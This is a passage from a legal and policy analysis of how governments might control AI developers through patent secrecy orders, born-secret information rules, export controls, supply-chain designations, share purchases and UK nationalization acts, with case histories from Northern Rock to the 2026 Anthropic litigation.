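An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed each year for as long as it thinks the national interest requires. Orders continue without annual renewal during a war or a declared national emergency. The committee found that the emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 had kept orders in force without review until March 1979. An inventor can ask the commissioner to rescind an order and, if that fails, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

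The order covers the invention itself, not just the application. Without permission, the inventor may not publish it or describe it to anyone who did not already know about it, including colleagues. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty* provision, a person who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The applicant can also lose the patent and any claim to compensation.

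Once the USPTO decides that an invention would qualify for a patent if not for the secrecy order, the applicant can ask the agency that requested the order to pay for the damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention. If the applicant and the agency cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of the amount it considers just, and the applicant can sue for the rest. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, and the department had denied ten of them.

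Inventors struggle to prove a loss because a secrecy order keeps them from the customers and investors whose interest would show the invention's value. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* gives the example of *Constant v. United States*, in which a court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and licensing deals could count as damage, but the inventor recovered nothing after trial because the evidence was speculative. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), an appeals court held that the act's compensation scheme was the only remedy, so an inventor could not bring a takings claim instead.

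The table shows how often the government uses these orders. The figures up to 2024 come from the USPTO, as collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures come from a secondary source, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, but they are consistent with the official total for 2024.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Rescinded | In force at year's end |
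|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

The USPTO received about 475,000 new patent applications in fiscal 2025 (USPTO 2026), or roughly 4,700 for every new secrecy order. The jump in new orders in 2024 came mostly from the Navy and the Air Force, which sponsored 281 of the 356.

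Orders on private inventors are the most open to challenge because they forbid speech before it happens, which is called prior restraint. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) called them constitutionally suspect. But the House committee found in 1980 that no court had tested the act against the First Amendment, and the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no challenge since.

An AI developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, since the USPTO never sees model weights and training methods that a company keeps as trade secrets. If the developer does apply, a secrecy order stops it from disclosing the method but not from training models with it, and does not give the government the weights. A rival that discovers the same method without knowing of the order can publish it without committing an offence.

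### Ordinary classification

Presidents run the classification system by executive order, relying mainly on their control of the executive branch. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Under President Carter's 1978 order, which the House committee quoted, officials could not classify the results of private research that did not use classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in those results.

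This limit exists because government employees and contractors promise to protect secrets in return for access to them, and a researcher who has never had access has made no such promise. A president who declared a private company's training method "top secret" would be trying to regulate the public without a statute, which is much the same problem Truman had when he seized the steel mills.

A developer that cooperates with the government can bring part of its work into the classification system. If it trains a model for the Pentagon under a classified contract, or on classified data, officials can classify the result. They could also classify a copy of the weights that the government had bought, but this probably would not restrict what the company did with its own copy. Cheng and Katzke expect security clearances for researchers, but these would help the government only with those who accepted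 them.

### How Congress put nuclear technology under state control

Congress went much further with nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information about atomic bombs after the war (Quist 2002, *Security Classification of Information*). The Act named the protected information Restricted Data. It is often called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, and no official has to classify it first.

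The act also gave the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian body, ownership of all fissile material in the country (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). The commission also owned nearly all the plants that could produce this material in quantity. Private owners of fissile material were entitled to just compensation.

Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones. Inventors had to report such inventions to the Atomic Energy Commission, and a Patent Compensation Board considered what the government owed them. Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues held a 1940 patent on slowing neutrons, a process early reactors depended on, but the government did not settle with them until 1953, for $300,000.

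Later laws loosened these controls so that companies could build a civilian nuclear industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 narrowed the patent ban to weapons and let companies own reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel too. The weapons patent ban is still in force, and *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, from the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), lists it alongside secrecy orders as a security exception to US patent law. The Restricted Data category also still exists. Officials can remove information from it, and the U.S. Code lets them put some of it back.

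The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest American precedent for an exclusive state project, because it covered the material, plants, inventions and information. But the government had paid for almost all of this during the war, so Congress was mostly keeping a monopoly the state already had. Applying the same ownership rules to AI chips and model weights would take them from companies, which could require compensation under the Takings Clause. Copying the rules on information would cost the government less, and a magazine tested those rules in court in 1979.

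### The hydrogen bomb article

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews. The government offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, and sued when the magazine refused. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction later that month.

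The government argued that even public information could become secret if someone combined it in a way that revealed something new. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article described the essential design of the weapon and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's programme knew it. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the same facts, and that other countries already had them or could get them.

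Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from Morland's article, since building one takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner, at a time when only five countries had one. He also reasoned that a nuclear war, unlike a wrongful order silencing the magazine, could never be put right.

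The magazine appealed, but the government dropped its suit in September, a day after another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that described the main concepts (Babcock and O'Toole 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 without an opinion. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and the article came out in November (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*). No higher court has ruled on whether born-secret rules can stop a private person from publishing, and Warren's decision does not bind other judges.

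### The Pentagon Papers and computer code

Eight years earlier, in *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. Justice Stewart would have allowed one only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat this as the test an AI secrecy law would have to pass. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, but Warren applied the same test and found that the government had met it.

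Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment. He relied most on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly prohibited disclosing Restricted Data. The government had no comparable statute in 1971, and it would not have one today if it tried to stop an AI developer from publishing a training method. A new law would fix that, but the government would still need to prove the harm.

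The First Amendment protects code and weights only if they count as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption code online. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the source code was protected because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held that source code was protected in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed.

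Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which give instructions to a machine. That seems right for weights that a company keeps on its own servers. A university group that released weights alongside a paper, so that others could check its results, would have a stronger argument that it was communicating ideas.

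### What an AI version of Restricted Data would have to define

The Atomic Energy Act may already cover a few models. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that a model's weights could be Restricted Data if users can extract nuclear weapons information from them. They think the risk is greater for open-weight models, because a developer that keeps the weights private can filter the model's answers. The act could therefore give the government a reason to block a release. It would not cover the rest of the developer's research and would be a poor basis for taking control of the company.

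To cover AI more generally, Congress would have to define which information is secret and when it becomes secret. It would also have to decide who may hold the information, how officials can release it, and what happens if it is already public. Defining which information is secret was fairly easy for nuclear weapons because their designs have almost no civilian use, but the AI methods that produce a dangerous model can also produce a good translation tool.

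Model weights would be the easiest to define, since they are a specific file. Congress could cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which a developer would know in advance. But that limit would include some harmless models and miss dangerous ones as training became more efficient. Tests of dangerous abilities would be a better measure, but nobody can run them until the model exists, so the law would have to treat new weights as secret until testing finished. To let developers run their ordinary business, the law would also need to license them and their cloud companies to hold the weights, and make clear that selling access to a model does not disclose its weights.

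A training method is much harder to define. It might be a few lines of code or a sentence that one researcher says to another. Congress could cover methods that greatly reduce the cost of training advanced models, but researchers often won't know whether a method does that until they have tried it at scale. A criminal law can be challenged as too vague if people cannot tell whether they are breaking it. A born-secret rule would also apply to a student who found the method independently.

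A born-secret rule this broad would also give the government a power over know-how that it lacks now. Trade secret law protects the former employer, which can choose not to sue when a researcher takes a method to a new company. Under the born-secret rule, the researcher would need the government's permission to share the method, even if neither company objected. The government could use the rule to stop the method from spreading, but not to make the researcher teach it to a state project.

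The government can do little to make a published paper secret, because readers abroad will have copies. Officials could still argue, as they did against *The Progressive*, that a new article combining public results reveals something that none of those results revealed alone. That argument could apply much more widely with AI systems, which can combine far more material than Morland did. Zhang and Henderson ask when such a synthesis would become classified. The law would have its greatest effect on papers that researchers have written but not yet published, where the First Amendment objection is also strongest.

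### The case for and against such a law

Mark and Scher compare algorithmic advances to nuclear science and argue that classification could keep dangerous methods from malicious actors and foreign rivals. The history of the atomic bomb gives this argument some support. Physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding results before the government asked them to. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher quote Quist's suggestion that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

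This is good evidence that keeping one result secret can delay a rival. It is weaker evidence for classifying a whole field, because the physicists knew which measurement mattered and few people could repeat it. AI researchers work in many countries, and an American law would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the same method.

The government would also have difficulty proving the harm. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI comparable to what the government could show for nuclear weapons, and they found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks. Evidence about a specific result, such as tests showing that a particular model helps people make a pathogen, would give officials a better chance than a general warning about superintelligence.

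Another objection is that secrecy would hide mistakes as well as dangerous methods. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, told Warren that the country's security depended on open debate and not on an ineffective system of classification. The argument is stronger for AI than it was for Morland's article, because outside researchers need technical details to look for faults that developers have missed in their models. The House committee's findings also suggest that officials would keep too much secret for too long, since nobody outside the defence agencies had checked whether individual patent orders were justified.

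Zhang and Henderson doubt that controlling information is the right approach. They point to John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using public sources. They suggest that if many people can work out the information, governments should concentrate on the later steps needed to cause harm. For nuclear weapons, that means guarding plutonium. A government worried about rival AI projects might similarly get more from controlling chips.

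A licensing system for releasing models would be easier to defend than a born-secret rule. Mark and Scher think it could survive if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government had to justify each refusal. They rely partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Congress could therefore probably restrict the release of the most capable models' weights. Restricting training methods would be harder, and the government could probably block a particular paper only by showing that it was dangerous.

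A valid secrecy law could also hinder pooling. If the law barred access to weights without permission, the government would need authority to share them with foreign partners, much as the Atomic Energy Act has separate provisions for international cooperation.

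## Control through contracts, export controls and share purchases in the United States

Cheng and Katzke expected the US government to gain control over AI developers gradually, without seizing them. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on this. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence work, the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, and several departments acquired shares in companies they considered strategic. These actions gave the government real power over companies, but no right to take a developer's model weights.

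### Two designations under two statutes

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop every restriction on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

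After Anthropic refused Hegseth's February ultimatum, the government did more than change suppliers. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

Section 3252 of title 10, the older of the two laws, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers acts by "any person" and its list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that an exclusion under the 2018 act could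 extend to all federal contracts.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the 2018 act must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the section 3252 designation in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin (2026) granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 but did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products.

The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. In its order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The exclusion under the 2018 act therefore stayed in force regardless of the outcome in the San Francisco court.

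### Why the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic

Lin decided the section 3252 case on August 27. The Pentagon's justification was essentially a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who argued that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin held that the statute covers covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

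Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on a defence system. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

That evidence could hurt Anthropic in a later dispute over weights, because it suggests that the company already supplies models for systems outside its control. Anthropic could answer that running a model on a cloud company's servers does not let officials copy the weights.

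Lin also found procedural faults. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth had asserted this, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before the designation, since it had shown no urgency.

She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In his memorandum, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's conduct also made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here", and in April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The government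 conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority read "manipulate" to mean only to skilfully arrange, operate or control, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), so the government does not have to show a bad motive. Because Anthropic shapes what Claude will do, it could fall within the definition even if its motives were good.

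Katsas responded to the evidence about deployed models by reasoning that Anthropic makes new training choices for each new version of Claude, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He accepted that Hegseth could choose to stop using Claude outright rather than slowly investigate every contractor's use of it. He also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later saw the government's material, responded to it, and lost its request for reconsideration.

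The majority disagreed with Lin most directly about speech. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon kept offering it work until negotiations broke down. This persuasively explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but explains less well why Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from the civilian business of Pentagon contractors, which was part of the case before Lin.

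Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares that concern. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

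The statutory question is closer than either side suggests. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list as covering only things like the specific ones before it, which helps Henderson. But the list also includes "extract data", which someone can do without malice, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute has "adversary". The majority relied on such differences in saying it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252.

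On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

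For now, the decision gives the Pentagon more leverage over every supplier that wants military work. But neither statute lets the Pentagon order Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude, and the exclusion was also limited. The Justice Department told Lin that the section 3252 designation let contractors keep using Claude for non-military work. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

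### The export-control order of June 12

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June had a much wider effect. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the department ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order also covered foreigners working for American companies. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so the order amounted to a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

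Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. Commerce let the company offer Mythos 5 to selected organizations on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

Commerce relied on its export powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without making a general rule. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, as Lawfare notes.

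An obvious weakness of the legal theory is that someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over the internet is not in itself an export. An answer might contain controlled technology, such as a method for making a weapon part, but the Harvard Law Review notes that the department has said potential access to such material does not count as releasing it.

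Commerce could have tried to control the weights by adding them to its list of restricted items. A Biden administration rule would have done this, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Even a control on weights might not cover customers who never receive them. The policy analyst Alasdair Phillips-Robins told Gizmodo that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

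No court tested the theory, because Anthropic complied without suing and Commerce withdrew the order within three weeks. A lawsuit would have been unusually hard to win. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Lin partly relied on when she set aside the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic could still have brought constitutional claims or argued that Commerce had acted entirely outside its authority, but the Supreme Court likened the latter argument to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Wilfully violating an export order is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would defy one to create a test case.

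The order also gave the government some power over Anthropic's staff. When Commerce relaxed the Mythos 5 restrictions on June 26, it said in a letter that Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence, according to Tech Policy Press. This implies that they had needed one before. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so a similar order could stop much of a developer's research team from working on its newest model.

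Commerce officials did not have to explain publicly why they had chosen Anthropic. Just Security, another website on national security law, called the reason unclear and reported speculation about a link to the Pentagon dispute. A developer that suspected retaliation could sue under the First Amendment, but it would have to prove the link, which Anthropic failed to do before the D.C. Circuit.

### The voluntary framework

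OpenAI accepted limits on its next model under pressure from the administration, without a comparable order. On June 26 it confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organizations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Because OpenAI had agreed, it had no formal decision to challenge.

The R Street Institute described the Fable order as exactly the mandatory approval system that June's executive order on voluntary model-sharing had disclaimed. The left-leaning Center for American Progress considers the framework itself voluntary "in name only", a view close to Conner's.

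That is probably how developers experience the framework, though it has little legal force of its own. A company that ignores it breaks no law. Developers cooperate because Commerce could send another export-control letter, and they have known since June that such a letter can take a model off the market within a day.

The government can also grant export licences in exchange for things it could not demand directly. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. The 2018 act forbids the Commerce Department to charge a fee for a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the companies wanted the sales and had little reason to sue.

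### Shares in Intel and other companies

Intel's deal with the government followed similar pressure. In early August 2025 President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. About two weeks later the company agreed to sell the government just under 10% of its shares. The government paid $8.9 billion, all of it already intended for Intel: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure military chips.

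The Pentagon also agreed in July 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, with rights that could bring its holding to about 15%. In January 2026 it announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris, one of its suppliers.

These deals rest on general spending powers. The CHIPS Act does not mention buying shares, but it lets the commerce secretary enter into "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. The Pentagon used Title III of the Defense Production Act for the MP Materials deal. The government can argue that if it may attach conditions to funding, it may ask for shares as one of them, and that taxpayers then benefit if the company does well.

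The main objection is that Congress says so when it wants the government to become a shareholder. In the 2008 bank rescue, it told the Treasury to obtain warrants (rights to buy shares). The Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it rejected the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources*. The objection is especially strong for Intel, because Congress had approved the grants to get factories built. In exchange for the shares, the government gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grants or share in profits.

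A larger stake could create another legal problem. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 requires an agency to have specific authority from Congress before it acquires a corporation that will act as an agency. This requirement almost certainly does not cover a passive 10% holding in Intel, but it might cover a majority holding in an AI developer with officials directing its research.

### Who could sue over a shareholding

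Even if one of these deals is unlawful, it may be hard to find anyone who can challenge it in court. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The company has agreed to the deal and usually does not want to undo it. Taxpayers generally lack standing to challenge government spending, and individual members of Congress usually lack standing to sue a president for ignoring Congress's powers. A competitor that lost business because of the government's stake would have a better chance of establishing standing.

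Shareholders harmed when the government takes a stake in their company may be unable to sue, because the claim may belong to the company. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion rescue loan. A shareholder, Starr International, sued. In 2015 a trial judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but he awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out the claim in 2017, holding that it belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue.

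If an AI developer's board agreed to sell the government a stake, the government could therefore probably keep it, even if a judge would have found the deal unlawful. This makes a negotiated purchase much safer for the government than the Sanders bill, which would give every large AI company a reason to sue.

### What each method controls

Owning shares does not automatically give the government a say in how a company operates. Its Intel shares come with no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most questions.

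When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the U.S. government obtained a golden share that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants early. That September, U.S. Steel reportedly dropped a plan to wind down work at an Illinois mill after officials threatened to use the veto. The government got this share through its power to review foreign takeovers, so it could not demand one on the same basis from an AI developer without foreign investors.

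| Method | Model weights | Staff | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | No access | No control | Financial pressure only |
| Export-control order | Can block transfers to foreigners | Can bar foreign employees from a model | Can delay research and releases |
| Voluntary framework | Early access to the model, but no known right to a copy | No control | Some influence before release |
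| Passive shares, as at Intel | No access | No control | Very little |
| Golden share, as at U.S. Steel | Could include a veto on moving them abroad | Could include a veto on closing a laboratory | A veto over listed decisions |

These powers mostly let the government exclude a company or stop it from acting, and they are easier to use than a power to command. The government can refuse to buy from a company, or refuse it a licence, and leave the company to sue while the restriction is in force. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier. If the government orders a company to deliver something, the company can refuse and make officials show a court which law requires it. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both exclusion and an order under the Defense Production Act. It carried out only the exclusion, and Anthropic lost defence work but kept its own restrictions.

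The government can compel a company by withholding something the company badly needs. Nvidia agreed to share revenue to get its export licences, while Anthropic was prepared to lose its Pentagon work. An export order that kept a developer's best models off the market for a year would put far more pressure on the developer, and the government might well be able to bargain for shares, changes to a model, or even a copy of the weights. The Supreme Court has limited what officials can demand in return for a building permit, but it has not applied those limits to export licences.

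This kind of bargaining would suit a government that wanted to contribute a model to a joint project, but it would be less useful for making that project the only one in the world. Export controls could cut a developer off from foreign customers and many of its researchers, but a company with American staff and customers could keep training models at home. The government would need a different law to stop that.

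## Nationalization powers in the United Kingdom

The legal obstacles to taking over an AI developer are much lower in the United Kingdom than in the United States. Parliament can pass an act that transfers a company to the state, and no British court can strike it down. The government did this to a bank in 2008 and to a steelmaker in 2026, and in both cases the owners' main remaining argument was about money.

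### Why a court cannot strike down the act

The UK has no written constitution that ranks above ordinary legislation. Under parliamentary sovereignty, an act of Parliament is the highest form of domestic law, and judges must apply it. An act can transfer assets compulsorily and cancel existing contracts, according to the Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?*

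In *R (Jackson) v. Attorney General* (2005), several judges suggested that courts might refuse to apply an act that attacked the rule of law, for example by abolishing judicial review. An act that took over a company and offered some payment would fall far short of such an attack.

Parliament can cancel a right that a court has just recognized. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled three to two in *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (reported in 1965) that the Crown owed compensation even though the destruction was lawful. Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to compensation for such wartime destruction, including destruction that had already happened.

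The 1965 act covers only damage and destruction. If ministers used the royal prerogative (powers the Crown holds without a statute) to requisition an AI developer's computers in a war, the owner could still cite *Burmah Oil* and demand payment.

Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a court can declare that an act of Parliament breaches the European Convention on Human Rights. The act stays in force, and the government has no legal duty to change it. But the Institute for Government notes that ministers would face pressure to change it, and that the owner could take a claim to the European Court of Human Rights.

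Ministers' regulations are easier to challenge in court than an act of Parliament. A nationalization act often lets ministers set the date, the assets and the compensation scheme by regulation. A court can quash regulations that go beyond the act, are irrational or result from an unfair procedure, and usually also those that breach the European Convention on Human Rights. An AI developer's lawyers would therefore look for ways the minister exceeded the powers Parliament granted. Parliament could leave them very few grounds for such a challenge by writing the act for one company.

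### What the European Convention requires the state to pay

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects property but lets a state take it in the public interest, under conditions set by law and by "the general principles of international law". The article does not mention compensation. The European Court of Human Rights set the standard for compensation in its judgments, most fully in *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986).

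That case concerned a 1977 act that nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies. The government based compensation on the average value their shares would have had on the stock exchange over the six months to the end of February 1974. It took over the companies more than three years later, after prices in general had risen by about 80%, and made no adjustment for inflation. The former owners called the payments grossly inadequate.

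The Strasbourg court ruled against them. It held that a state must normally pay an amount "reasonably related" to the property's value, but that aims such as economic reform may justify paying less than the market price. The court would accept Parliament's choice of terms unless that choice was manifestly without reasonable foundation. In a House of Lords debate that November, Lord Monson called this a "highly curious" reading of the article (Hansard, 1986).

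The standard gives the British government more discretion over compensation than the Fifth Amendment gives the American government. For example, a recent government bill on compulsory purchase widens the circumstances in which officials can exclude "hope value", the extra price that land commands because someone might get permission to build on it. The government says in its *European Convention on Human Rights Memorandum* on the bill that this is compatible with the Convention. A minister might use similar grounds to try to exclude the value of AI models that a developer has not yet trained. That would be harder to justify, because investors pay mostly for future models.

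Foreign owners can also invoke international law, which has traditionally required fuller compensation for them, although states have long disagreed about how much. The court held in *Lithgow* that the Convention's reference to international law protects only foreigners, who usually have no vote in the country that takes their property.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, ran short of funding in September 2007 and survived on loans from the Bank of England. When the government could not find an acceptable buyer, it introduced the Banking (Special Provisions) Bill on February 19, 2008. The bill became law two days later, and the Treasury took all the bank's shares the next day.

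The act required the independent valuer to assume that the government had withdrawn its financial support and would provide no more. The Treasury's compensation scheme added the assumptions that the bank could not continue as a going concern and that it was in administration, a form of insolvency. A bank in that position would have had to sell its mortgages during a financial crisis. The valuer concluded that the shares were worth nothing.

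SRM Global, a hedge fund with a large holding in Northern Rock, and other shareholders challenged these assumptions. They argued that the bank's assets exceeded its debts and that it had only run short of cash, so the state would take it for nothing and later make a profit. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge in 2009, reasoning that the bank was still operating only because of public support and that shareholders had no right to the value that support had created. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint from shareholders in 2012, partly because paying them would encourage other banks to count on a rescue.

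The courts accepted the assumption that Northern Rock was insolvent because the bank would almost certainly have failed without help. The government could make similar assumptions about an AI developer that had run out of money and relied on public loans, but they would be much harder to defend for a profitable developer.

### British Steel

Jingye, a Chinese company, bought British Steel in March 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In 2025 Jingye considered closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country. The government introduced an emergency bill on Saturday, April 12, 2025, and it became law the same day, according to Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2024-26*.

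The 2025 act gave ministers powers of compulsion but did not take Jingye's shares. According to the official notes to the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025), ministers could direct how a steel company in England used its assets and order it to sign contracts and make payments. Ministers could enter the premises and run the business in the company's name if it disobeyed or they thought it might. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse was a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

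Jingye had complained that the plant cost about £700,000 a day. The National Audit Office found in March 2026 that the government was spending around £1.3 million a day to run the company, according to The Chemical Engineer's *British Steel is now owned by the public*.

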